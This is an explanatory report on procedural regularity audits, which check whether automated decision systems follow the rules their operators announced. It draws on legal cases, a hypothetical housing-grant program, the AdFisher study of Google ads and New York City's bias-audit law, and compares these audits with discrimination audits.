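# Procedural regularity audits: checking whether automated decision systems work as promised

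## What procedural regularity means and what counts as breaking it

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, decisions about people. Governments use such systems to decide who receives a benefit, which tax returns to examine more closely and who is selected in a visa lottery. Banks and employers use them to sort applicants. Most people subject to these decisions see only a list of conditions, a form and a result, so they cannot tell whether the software applied those conditions. In a procedural regularity audit, someone independent of the operator checks whether the system followed the operator's announced rule in every case. The auditor does not judge whether the rule is good or how its results affect different groups.

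Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, whereas social scientists had used the word only for field experiments that measure discrimination. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study of how forensic laboratories test DNA-analysis software, adopt a narrower definition from Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in which an audit is an independent assessment of a particular target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. By that definition, a researcher who studies a search engine just to learn how it ranks pages is not auditing it, because the researcher is not checking it against a stated expectation.

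### The definition and its four guarantees

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes procedural regularity as decisions being "made under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". This assures the person affected by a decision that the operator applied the same procedure to her as to everyone else, and that nobody designed the procedure to disadvantage her in particular. The second assurance is needed because a rule can be written in general terms and still target one person. For example, if a tax authority's software gave extra weight to filers with a certain postal code, gender and birth month, that combination would often identify a single person.

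Kroll and colleagues then list four things that a well-designed computer system can guarantee:

- The operator used the same policy for every decision.
- The operator fully specified the policy, and reliably recorded it, before anyone knew who the particular decision subjects would be.
- The policy and the inputs to a decision are enough to reproduce that decision.
- Where a decision needs random inputs, no interested party controls them.

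These requirements depend on one another. Applying one policy to everyone offers little protection if the operator wrote it after reading the applications, because the operator could still have designed it to help or hurt a particular applicant. Without reproducibility, an outsider would have to trust that the operator met the other requirements.

The list does not require the operator to publish the policy. If a tax authority disclosed which entries on a return it treats as signs of fraud, those entries would soon stop being useful for detecting it. Kroll and colleagues argue that in such cases the public can at least know that the decisions followed some fixed rule, and cryptographic tools let an operator prove this without revealing the rule. Publishing the rule would not show that the operator applied it, since someone selected for a tax examination could read the whole rule and still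 not know whether she was selected under it.

### Where the idea comes from in law

Kroll and colleagues trace procedural regularity to due process, the constitutional requirement that the state follow fair procedures when dealing with people. They cite *Marchant v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1894), in which the US Supreme Court found that a plaintiff had received due process because the general laws that determined her rights applied to everyone in a similar position. They also point to the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets procedures for most federal agencies.

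A closer parallel is the *Accardi* principle in American administrative law, which requires an agency to follow its own rules. It is named after the U.S. Supreme Court case *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). The Attorney General had issued a regulation leaving certain deportation decisions to a board's discretion, and Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had then dictated the board's decision in his case. The Court held that the Attorney General could not sidestep the board while the regulation remained in force. It objected to the board's alleged failure to exercise its own discretion, and did not consider whether refusing Accardi was a sound decision. Because the objection was to how the decision was made, it would have applied even to a sound refusal.

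The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959). Vitarelli worked for the Department of the Interior in a post from which the Secretary could dismiss him at any time without giving a reason. The Secretary nevertheless cited national security, and the department had an order prescribing the procedure for security dismissals. The department broke that order in three ways. Its charges were less specific than the order required, its questions at the hearing strayed into Vitarelli's politics and whether he was "a religious man", and it used information from a named informant without letting him cross-examine that informant. The Court ordered his reinstatement, although the law itself had not entitled him to any procedure. Justice Frankfurter, who agreed on this point, wrote that courts should hold an agency strictly to "the standards by which it professes its action to be judged".

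This protection is limited. The Court left the Secretary free to dismiss Vitarelli again the next day, provided he did so lawfully. The Justice Department's *Agency Rules as Constraints on the Exercise of an Agency's Statutory Discretion* (1983) explains that a rule binds an agency until the agency amends or revokes it, but that an agency may usually decide case by case without making a rule. Mastrodimos (2023), writing about the deadlines that agencies set for themselves, offers two reasons why agencies bind themselves anyway: a binding rule makes it harder for future leaders to reverse the current leadership's preferences, and it makes the agency's threats of enforcement credible, so that companies comply without waiting for enforcement.

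The legal basis of the principle is also unsettled. In *The Accardi Principle*, Merrill (2006) found that the Supreme Court had hinted at three different theories of its source. In *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp.* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia derived it from due process, but added that an agency does not violate the Constitution every time it violates its own rules. So even if an auditor shows that a system departed from its announced rule, whether a court would act depends on what kind of rule it was and who made it. This body of law does not cover a private lender's published criteria.

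### Announced rule, governing law, claimed performance

Vecchione and colleagues put it more broadly, saying that an algorithm violates procedural regularity when it fails to function "as promised and in a consistent manner". Operators promise more than rules, so the phrase covers at least three standards that an auditor might use to measure a system. A hypothetical city housing grant shows how these standards differ.

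The city's leaflet promises the grant to any household whose income in the month of application is under 2,000. A contractor writes the program that decides applications. The program averages the household's monthly income over the twelve months ending with the month of application, and pays if the average is under 2,000.

The program breaks the announced rule. But if the ordinance behind the grant defines income as a yearly average, the program complies with the governing law and the leaflet is wrong. An auditor who worked only from the ordinance would report no fault, even though the city had misled everyone who read the leaflet. *Vitarelli* was the opposite case, because the department's own order imposed substantial requirements that the law did not. An auditor should therefore name the standard before reporting a breach.

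Law is also the harder standard to apply. Kroll and colleagues point out that code describes exactly what the computer will do, while legislators are often vague on purpose, so people can still argue over whether even well-made software does what the law requires. An auditor needs a specification, meaning the promised behaviour in a form precise enough to check a decision against. "Income in the month of application under 2,000" is nearly a specification, but someone still has to decide whether it means income before or after tax.

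To check a claim about performance, an auditor has to look at many decisions together. If the city says that its program gets 99 applications in 100 right, a single wrong refusal doesn't disprove the claim. False performance claims can cause serious harm. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation therapy machine that regulators approved based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed it to deliver unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths.

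People also disagree over what an operator claimed. Vecchione and colleagues describe a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had not used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The testers had used the default threshold, 80%, and replied that police departments were likely to do the same. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine systems in actual use. This seems correct wherever the operator's claim is about what happens to real people, but it would be less fair to a manufacturer that had said plainly which setting its claim assumed.

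### Five ways to break the housing-grant rule

The contractor's averaging is the simplest breach, a wrong rule. Three households show its effect.

| Household | Income before the month of application | Income in that month | Twelve-month average | Decision under the leaflet | Program's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | 2,600 for ten months, then 900 | 900 | 2,317 | Grant | Refusal |
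| Seasonal work | 1,500 for eleven months | 2,400 | 1,575 | Refusal | Grant |
| Steady wage | 1,700 for eleven months | 1,700 | 1,700 | Grant | Grant |

The program treats all three households alike. The contractor fixed the averaging rule before anyone applied, and anyone with the code and the income figures can reproduce each result. If "the policy" means whatever the code does, the program meets all four of Kroll and colleagues' guarantees. It fails only because the rule in the code differs from the rule in the leaflet, which is why the word "announced" matters so much in their definition. Complaints will not reliably reveal the fault either. The household that lost a job may protest, but the seasonal workers have no reason to, and the household on a steady wage would notice nothing. Kroll and colleagues make the general point that people who check only their own decisions cannot be relied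 on to report departures in their favour.

A rule can also change midway. In June the money runs low, and an official lowers the income limit inside the program to 1,800 without telling anyone. A household with an income of 1,900 that applied on the 3rd gets a grant, but a neighbouring household with the same income that applies on the 10th does not. The city is entitled to change its limit, and if it had announced in May that 1,800 would apply from 5 June, the same two decisions would have been regular. The breach is worse if the official picks the new figure after looking through the pending applications, because the policy is then no longer set before the applicants are known.

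Accardi alleged special treatment, which also occurs when a deputy director phones to have a cousin's file marked as approved and the income test never runs. The same favour is harder to spot when it is written as a line of code that waives the test for two named streets. The program runs that line on every file it reads, so the line looks like a rule, and an auditor who checks only whether the code ran the same way each time will miss it.

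Next, suppose that the program reads incomes from a live tax database that overwrites old figures, and nobody keeps a copy of what the program read. It refuses a household in March, but approves the same application when an auditor reruns it in September. The tax office may have corrected an error in between, or someone may have altered the code, and nobody can tell which. The March refusal may have been correct, but the city has breached procedural regularity because it cannot show that it was. Kroll and colleagues mention that results can also be irreproducible when a program chooses a random value based on how long it has been running, which varies with whatever else the computer is doing.

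In the last case, 800 households qualify, the money covers 100 grants, and the city promises a random draw, so each household has a one-in-eight chance. The deputy director runs the draw, finds the cousin missing from the list of winners, and runs it again. The chance that the cousin wins at least once in twenty runs is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. An honest draw could have produced the list that the city finally publishes, so studying the list won't reveal the reruns. Kroll and colleagues note that tumbling balls in a drum yields only a few numbers an hour, whereas a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. They say that the operator of a fair draw must be unable to control or predict the outcome, and must be bound by the draw once it has happened. Predictability matters because an operator who knew the winning places in advance could put favoured applicants into them.

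### Why consistency matters, and the case of the bad rule

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan use a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's article "The Algorithmic Leviathan". Decisions may be arbitrary because the decision-maker is inconsistent or makes things up along the way. Procedural regularity remedies only this kind of arbitrariness. Decisions may also be arbitrary because there is no good reason for the basis on which they are made, even if the decision-maker applies it consistently. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes is arbitrary in this second sense, even if every runner in red shoes gets a place.

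Inconsistency wrongs people by treating like cases differently and by upsetting plans they made around the rules. Two households with the same income should get the same answer unless there is a reason to distinguish them, and an official's quiet edit to the program between their applications is not a reason. A worker who knows that only income in the month of application counts can apply as soon as the wages stop, or turn down overtime that month. The program that averages income over the year spoils those plans even though it treats everyone alike, so equal treatment is not enough. One of the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's eight requirements for governing by law is that official action match the declared rules. To an applicant who has read the leaflet, the yearly average is an unpublished rule. Fuller thought that judging people by such rules showed indifference to their "powers of self-determination",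 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016).

Departing from the announced rule also makes decisions harder to contest. The household that lost a job can bring a payslip for 900, which would settle the matter under the announced rule. Under the rule the program actually applies, the payslip proves very little, and neither the applicant nor the clerk knows why. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that once software has replaced caseworkers, people who can see that an agency has misapplied its rules may have nobody to tell.

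Procedural regularity is compatible with a terrible rule. Philosophers of law have long made this objection, usually citing slave law in the United States and apartheid law in South Africa, which officials could administer evenly. Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is a virtue in the knife whether it is used for good or bad purposes. According to *Formal justice* (Mandle, 2015), John Rawls used that phrase for the "impartial and consistent administration of laws and institutions, whatever their substantive principles", and treated the justice of the principles as a separate question.

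Some writers have nevertheless claimed more for regularity, including Justice Robert Jackson in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Shaughnessy v. Mezei* (1953). Mezei had lived in Buffalo for 25 years. When he returned from a trip abroad, the government held him on Ellis Island for nearly two years without a hearing, for reasons it refused to disclose. "Severe substantive laws can be endured if they are fairly and impartially applied," Jackson wrote, adding that one might well prefer Soviet law under American procedures to American law under Soviet ones. His argument is persuasive in Mezei's case, because Mezei had no rule to obey and no charge to answer. It is much less persuasive for people whom apartheid law classified by race, since they were harmed by the impartial application of that law.

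Fuller replied that lawmakers hesitate to write cruelty into public, general rules, so legality tends to restrain injustice. John Finnis argued similarly that a tyrant has no reason of his own to accept the discipline of acting consistently through law. Whatever its merits as history, this argument transfers badly to software because it depends on consistency being a burden to those in power. A program automatically applies a fixed scheme the same way every time, and a cruel rule is no harder to run than a kind one.

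The more modest claim that regularity is a precondition for evaluating a rule is easier to defend. Kroll and colleagues observe that if nobody can determine which algorithm made a decision, trying to verify that algorithm's other properties is fruitless. The same applies to political argument. If a city council debates whether monthly income is the right test for the grant while the contractor's program is running, it is debating a rule that has never been applied to any applicant. Regularity does not make the rule just, but the council cannot usefully criticise or amend the rule until that rule is in operation.

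American law generally requires a government to have a rational basis for its rules, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes, citing Creel and Hellman, that private companies are often free to decide for poor reasons or none. An employer has no announced rule to break until it publishes its criteria. If people then spend time applying because of those criteria, the employer has made something close to a promise, and departing from the criteria wrongs those applicants in the way that breaking a promise does.

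Consistency is perhaps hardest to defend when a reasonable rule is applied to an unusual person. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system that assessed whether people with illnesses qualified for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems, because that person was an amputee. The software could apply its rule to that entry perfectly regularly, but a human official who saw the person would have known at once that something was wrong. Operators can leave room for such cases, provided they say so beforehand. For example, the city could announce that a caseworker may waive the income limit for hardship, with written reasons. A waiver under that clause is part of the rule, but without the clause it would be special treatment, even if the household deserved it.

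## How these audits differ from discrimination audits

Few published audits of automated decision systems check whether an operator kept to its own rule. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of systems in public use. Of these, 21 dealt mainly with discrimination, 29 with distortion (such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets), and 12 with exploitation or misjudgement. None of these categories covers an operator that departs from an announced rule. Discrimination audits are probably overrepresented, because Bandy's search terms included "algorithmic bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". An operator can pass a discrimination audit and fail a procedural regularity audit, or the reverse, so the public learns very little from hearing only that a system has been audited.

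### Two questions about the same decisions

A procedural regularity auditor compares each decision with the announced rule, while a discrimination auditor compares how people are treated. The discrimination auditor may compare results between groups or look at how a system treats two applicants who differ only in race, sex or another protected trait.

| | Procedural regularity audit | Discrimination audit |
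|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the operator do what it announced, in every case? | Do people fare worse because of a protected trait, or does one group fare worse than another? |
| Standard | The operator's own rule or claim, written as a specification | Anti-discrimination law, or a chosen measure of equality |
| Comparison | Each decision with the result the rule required | Group with group, or matched applicant with matched applicant |
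| Data | The specification and the decision records | Results and group membership |
| Legal basis | An agency's duty to follow its own rules; laws against deceiving customers | Civil rights statutes |
| What a failure proves | The operator departed from its rule in particular, identifiable cases | Results differ between groups, or the trait changed the treatment; whether that is unlawful needs further argument |

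A procedural regularity audit can recompute every grant decision even if the city has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity, whereas a discrimination auditor would first have to collect or estimate that information. But the discrimination auditor can work without the code, the leaflet or the operator's cooperation, by sending in matched applicants.

American courts distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that has unequal results and lacks an adequate justification. The disparate impact doctrine is now in dispute. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing it contradicts Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. Some states, by contrast, are expanding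 their discrimination laws. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, that prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

The duty of agencies to follow their own rules does not bind private lenders, but consumer law may partly fill that gap. New York City, for example, prohibits deceptive practices in the sale, rental or loan of consumer goods and services, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). A lender that publishes one set of criteria and applies another might well be breaking that law, regardless of the race of the applicants it rejects.

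### From paired testers to simulated users

Discrimination audits are much older than automated decision systems. Vecchione and colleagues trace them to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination. Civil rights statutes did not yet exist, so some groups took their findings to the organisations they had tested and tried to persuade them to change.

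In a paired test, two people who differ in only one relevant way apply for the same home or job. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes an American experiment from the early 1970s in which pairs of observers, either white or from an ethnic minority, posed as couples looking for a home at 25 apartment houses and told the same story. The white couples heard that apartments were available 80% of the time, while the minority couples heard this less than half the time. That decade, the federal housing department sponsored much larger tests across the country, and the results influenced federal policy.

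The test used these landlords' treatment of the white couple as the standard for their treatment of the minority couple, so they did not have to announce a rule for it to work. For the same reason, a landlord who lied to every caller would have passed.

Researchers later switched to written applications, partly because two live testers never match exactly. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four varied résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, and employers called the Black applicants back much less often. Researchers now often write programs that impersonate website users.

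Such tests cover only part of a process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, although a good deal of further discrimination occurred after the first callback. A regularity auditor makes the same mistake by checking the program but not the clerk who can override it.

### Two groups of 5,000 applicants

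Suppose the contractor has corrected the housing-grant program so that it now tests income in the month of application, as promised in the leaflet. Ten thousand households apply, 5,000 each from groups A and B.

Suppose first that every decision follows the rule. In group A, 2,500 of the 5,000 households have an income under 2,000 and receive the grant, a rate of 50%. In group B, 1,750 of the 5,000 do, a rate of 35%. The selection-rate ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, here 35/50, or 0.70. American agencies that enforce employment law use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. If we apply that threshold to a benefit, the program fails, because it needed to approve at least 2,000 households in group B to pass. But an auditor who recomputed all 10,000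 decisions would find no error.

The ratio of 0.70 doesn't show why group B qualifies less often. Group B may be less poor, in which case the city can reply that it intends the grant for people with low incomes. Or group B's households may be larger, with several modest wages that together exceed a limit that doesn't adjust for household size. To decide whether the rule is unfair, someone has to examine the reasons for it.

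Suppose instead that 2,500 households in each group qualify, but the program misreads one bank's statements and refuses 250 qualifying households in each group. It approves 2,250 in each, so the ratio is 1.00. A discrimination auditor would find nothing to report, though the city has wrongly refused 500 households, a tenth of those entitled to the money.

A fault may not affect both groups so evenly. Suppose the program fails to match hyphenated surnames to tax records, and such names are much more common in group B. It wrongly refuses 50 qualifying households in group A and 450 in group B.

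| What happened | Approved in A | Approved in B | Selection-rate ratio | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program followed the rule throughout | 2,500 | 1,750 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Bank-statement fault | 2,250 | 2,250 | 1.00 | 500 |
| Surname fault | 2,450 | 2,050 | 0.84 | 500 |

With the surname fault, a qualifying household in group B is nine times as likely to be turned away as one in group A, yet the program still clears the four-fifths threshold. To discover the problem, an auditor has to combine the two kinds of audit, recomputing the decisions to find which refusals were wrong and checking which group each household belongs to.

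Automated systems often fail some groups more than others, and an average error rate would hide this. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions face recognition tools that fail on darker-skinned women, and a hospital resource-allocation system whose misjudgements mostly affect Black and lower-income patients.

Errors can even improve the ratio. If the city changed the program that followed the rule throughout so that it wrongly refused 500 qualifying households in group A, approvals would be 2,000 in group A and 1,750 in group B. The ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.875 without helping anyone in group B.

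### Google's Ad Settings: two tests in one study

Google's Ad Settings page let people see and edit what Google had inferred about their interests and characteristics. Google said it "helps you control the ads you see". *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) tested whether the page was complete and whether job ads differed by gender.

The program AdFisher opened fresh copies of a web browser, each simulating a new user with no history. It ran them in blocks of ten and randomly divided each block between two treatments. AdFisher compared only users from the same block, so day-to-day changes in the ads could not be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. The main experiments used 100 blocks, or 1,000 simulated users, who collected text ads from a news site, usually the Times of India.

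AdFisher then trained a statistical model on the ads that 900 of the users had received, to predict which treatment a user had undergone, and tested it on the other 100. If the treatment made no difference, the model would be right about half the time. To judge whether a better score might be luck, AdFisher shuffled the treatment labels within blocks a million times and counted how often the model's score would have been at least as high.

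For the gender test, half the simulated users set their gender to female on the Ad Settings page and half to male. All then visited 100 popular employment sites. In May 2014 the model predicted a user's gender correctly 93% of the time. The ads that best identified the men came from a coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed these ads 1,852 times to the male users and 318 times to the female users.

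When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the same service's ads appeared only 48 times, all to male users, which was too few for statistical significance. Of their five gender experiments, only the one in May gave a significant result, so the finding is good evidence about one advertiser's ads in one month but weak evidence about Google's advertising in general.

In a test of Google's Ad Settings page, 500 simulated users visited websites about substance abuse while 500 others waited. Only the visitors then saw ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed, which appeared 3,309 times and made up about 16% of the ads they received. Yet none of the visitors' Ad Settings pages listed any interests. This finding held up in three further experiments in July, one on the Guardian's website. In a similar test with websites about disability, only the visitors saw ads for mobility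 equipment, 1,076 times in total. This time Google added interests to their pages, but none directly related to disability. Tests with websites about infertility, mental disorders and adult content were inconclusive.

The same statistical method produced different kinds of findings. Google's policies allowed ads to differ by gender, so the job ads broke no promise. Datta and colleagues objected to them because encouraging men more than women to seek highly paid work could widen the pay gap. Their objection to the settings page was that it omitted information, regardless of who saw the rehabilitation ads. Google could have answered that objection by listing the missing information without changing the ads, but women would still have seen fewer ads for executive jobs.

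Assigning responsibility is also harder for the job ads than for the settings page, which Google alone controlled. Google, the coaching service or some interaction between them might have caused the difference in job ads, and Datta and colleagues could not tell which from outside. A follow-up paper, *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018), examines how several parties may contribute to such a result, and how a federal law that shields online platforms from some liability complicates the legal position. In the settings page case, Datta and colleagues suspected that the rehabilitation centre was targeting people who had visited its website, which was among the 100 sites that the simulated users visited. That would explain the ads, but not why the settings page failed to mention them.

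Google prohibited advertisers from following people around the web on the basis of health information, but it did not define health information, so counting ads could not settle whether Google had broken a promise. Datta and colleagues wrote at one point that they viewed the ads as violating this policy, and at another that they could not claim Google had violated its policies. Both statements can be true if the advertiser broke the rule and Google failed to enforce it.

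One promise did hold up. When simulated users deleted an interest in online dating from the page, the number of ads with related keywords fell to 34, compared with 109 for users who kept it. An experiment can confirm a promise that something will happen, but it can't confirm an absence of discrimination in the same way, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists.

### When the promise is not to discriminate

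Operators sometimes promise not to discriminate, and an auditor can check that promise like any other. Facebook, for example, promised to disable targeting by "ethnic affinity" for housing, employment and credit ads. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2017 that Facebook's system was still failing to stop discriminatory housing ads, as the advocacy group CDT (2018) noted in comments to the Federal Trade Commission. An auditor can test such a promise by submitting an ad of the kind that Facebook said it would block, and doesn't need statistics on who saw which ad.

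Keeping the promise would not have solved the problem either. Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, found that forbidding advertisers to use sensitive attributes was far from enough to prevent discrimination. For instance, an advertiser who can no longer select by ethnicity may still be able to select by neighbourhood.

The same limit applies to promises to ignore an attribute such as race. Kroll and colleagues show that a lender could design its system to prove that race played no part in its credit decisions. They add that people commonly ask whether a system discriminates unjustly even when it ignores such an attribute. If the lender's system relies on postal codes, its approval rates could differ sharply by race even if the proof is sound.

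A promise about results is stricter. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a US Justice Department case alleging that the company's software delivered housing ads unequally. Meta agreed to build a system that would make the people who saw a housing ad more similar, in sex and estimated race or ethnicity, to the people eligible to see it. In January 2023 the department announced numerical targets. The difference was to be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of the ads covered, and no more than 10% for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0% of them. An outside firm, Guidehouse, was to review compliance. The measurements compare groups, as in a discrimination audit, but the reviewer checks whether Meta did what it had agreed to do. Meta could meet the target for race or ethnicity even if 19% of the ads exceeded the limit, and a reviewer would rightly report that it had complied.

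### What New York City's bias audits leave out

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a discrimination audit and no other kind. An employer may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

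*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The paper prefers the term "disparate impact audit" because the auditors measure only that type of bias, and only by race and gender. The main calculation is the selection-rate ratio from the housing-grant example. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that the employer must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool evaluates. That notice is at least the beginning of an announced rule, but the bias audit does not test whether it is true.

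A call centre might tell applicants that its tool scores their recorded answers for clarity and product knowledge, when a programming error gives each applicant the score of the next person in the queue. If queue order is unrelated to race or gender and there are enough applicants, all groups will pass at about the same rate. The call centre can then publish a ratio of pass rates between groups close to 1.00, although it has judged every applicant on someone else's answers. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention a process for checking that the tool's predictions are valid.

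Even within its narrow scope, the law has worked badly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about, and the Comptroller's own summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), attributes part of the difficulty to employers who do not disclose that they use AI.

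The Comptroller's work was close to a procedural regularity audit, because the staff compared what the department did with what the law required it to do. The department promised improvements. According to the law firm WilmerHale, a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has since made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, and the mayor has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capacity. In November 2026 the firm was advising companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 should produce more bias audits, but it will not require anyone to check the call centre's scores.

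### Which question should come first

Raji and colleagues argue that people who debate the ethics of an AI system often don't first ask whether it works. They searched a database of over 800 incidents and found 283 in which the technology itself had failed. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

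The main argument Raji and colleagues make is that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so it should not be on the market. If a product does work, its benefits may be worth some harm, and people can reasonably disagree about the balance. Raji and colleagues add that failures to work are often easier to measure than other harms, and so harder for a vendor to dispute. They also criticise research that looks for the right trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because it assumes the system was accurate to begin with.

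This argument supports regularity audits only in part, since a system can follow its rule perfectly and still not work. Raji and colleagues themselves warn that a vendor may choose a specification that is inadequate for the problem. Their examples include software that is supposed to detect criminality from a person's face. Such software could apply one published formula to every face, and an auditor could confirm this, but there is no plausible connection between a face and criminal character for any formula to capture.

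The opposing worry is that a clean regularity audit helps protect an unjust rule. When the housing-grant program followed the leaflet in every decision, the city could truthfully have announced that independent auditors had checked 10,000 decisions and found no errors. Most people would have taken that to mean the program was fair, and households in group B would have found it harder to get anyone to listen to their complaints. Kroll and colleagues themselves call procedural regularity "merely one principle" for assessing a system's fairness.

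Vecchione and colleagues recount that discrimination audits began as a way for communities to pursue racial justice, but became detached from those communities as researchers sought greater statistical rigour. Audits that check a system against its operator's own rule could become even more detached, because the operator chooses the standard. Vecchione and colleagues also warn that operators may advertise a whole process as fair when only its technical parts are.

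These are good reasons for the city to publish approval rates by group next to the results of a regularity audit, but not to skip the recomputation. Without the recomputation, the 500 households refused because of their bank statements would never learn of the mistake.

For a benefit like the housing grant, it makes sense to recompute decisions before interpreting a low ratio, because only recomputation can show whether the ratio comes from the rule or from a fault in the code. The council has to decide whether to amend the rule if that is the cause, while the contractor has to repair any fault. If an employer has announced only that it looks for "motivated people", an auditor has nothing to recompute and can start comparing how groups fare straight away.

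## Establishing what was promised

Before recomputing any decisions, an auditor needs a specification, and few operators have one ready. The city's promises about the housing grant are scattered through documents that different people wrote for different readers. The ordinance creates the grant, the leaflet describes it to applicants, and a manual covers how caseworkers should handle difficult cases. The contract specifies what the contractor must build, and the contractor claims in its sales brochure that the program is accurate. The auditor collects all of these, along with press releases and the city's web pages, and records when each version applied, because each decision has to follow the rules in force when it was made.

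### From documents to testable rules

These documents will probably disagree somewhere. An ordinance usually prevails over a manual, and a manual over an email to the contractor. But under *Vitarelli*, an agency's own order can bind it to more than the law requires, so an auditor can't discard the lower-ranking document. For example, if the ordinance gives applicants 30 days to appeal, a manual that allows only 20 is wrong, but if the manual allows 40, the city should accept appeals for 40 days until it changes the manual, unless the ordinance forbids extensions.

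An auditor has no authority to settle some conflicts between documents. If a city's leaflet promises money to households that its ordinance excludes, for example, the city may have no power to pay them. The auditor should test the decisions against both documents, report both results and leave the legal question to the city's lawyers or a court.

The contract is between the contractor and the city, so it can't excuse wrongly refusing an applicant. But it often shows where a mistake began. If the city's staff wrote "average monthly income" into the contract, the contractor built what the city ordered, and the city must correct its instructions as well as the code. The brochure's accuracy claim matters to applicants mainly if the city repeats it to them.

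The auditor then rewrites each promise as a rule that any given decision either follows or breaks. Vague words cause most of the difficulty. "Income", for example, could mean income before or after tax, and it might or might not include a lodger's wages or pay earned in May but received in June. If the auditor picks one meaning without saying so, the city can dismiss the findings by picking another. It is safer to write down every reasonable reading, with the evidence for each, and check whether the choice affects the result.

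Refusing a household that earns 2,150 before tax and 1,890 after tax is wrong only if the limit applies to income after tax. A household that earns 1,700 before tax qualifies on either reading, so refusing it is wrong. The auditor should report these as separate findings. If the program counts income before tax for employees but after tax for the self-employed, the city can't defend this by saying that both readings are reasonable, unless it announced the distinction.

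The results go into a traceability table, which links each rule to the code that carries it out and to a test that checks it. Here are three rows for the grant, based on the contractor's original program and supposing that the ordinance allows a waiver for hardship:

| Source | Testable rule | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet: income in the month of application under 2,000 | Pay if total household income in that calendar month is below 2,000. Reading used: before tax. Alternative: after tax | Income module averages twelve months. Does not match | Income of 2,600 for ten months, then 900 for two. Expected result: grant |
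| Manual: allow 14 days for missing documents | No refusal for a missing document until 14 days after the city requests it. Reading used: calendar days. Alternative: working days | Reminder module closes the file after 14 calendar days. Matches | Payslip arrives on day 14. Expected result: file still open |
| Ordinance: a caseworker may waive the limit for hardship | Calls for judgment. No refusal over income until a named caseworker has recorded a decision on hardship | None found. The program sends refusals by itself | Income of 2,050 and a claim of hardship. Expected result: file waits for a caseworker |

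One test per row is rarely enough. For the income limit, the auditor would also try 1,999, 2,000 and 2,001, since programmers easily confuse "under" with "up to".

An auditor should work through the table from the documents to the code to find rules that nobody programmed, such as the hardship waiver. The auditor should also work back from the code to find instructions that no document authorises, such as the line that waives the income test for two named streets.

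### Colorado's unauthorised rules

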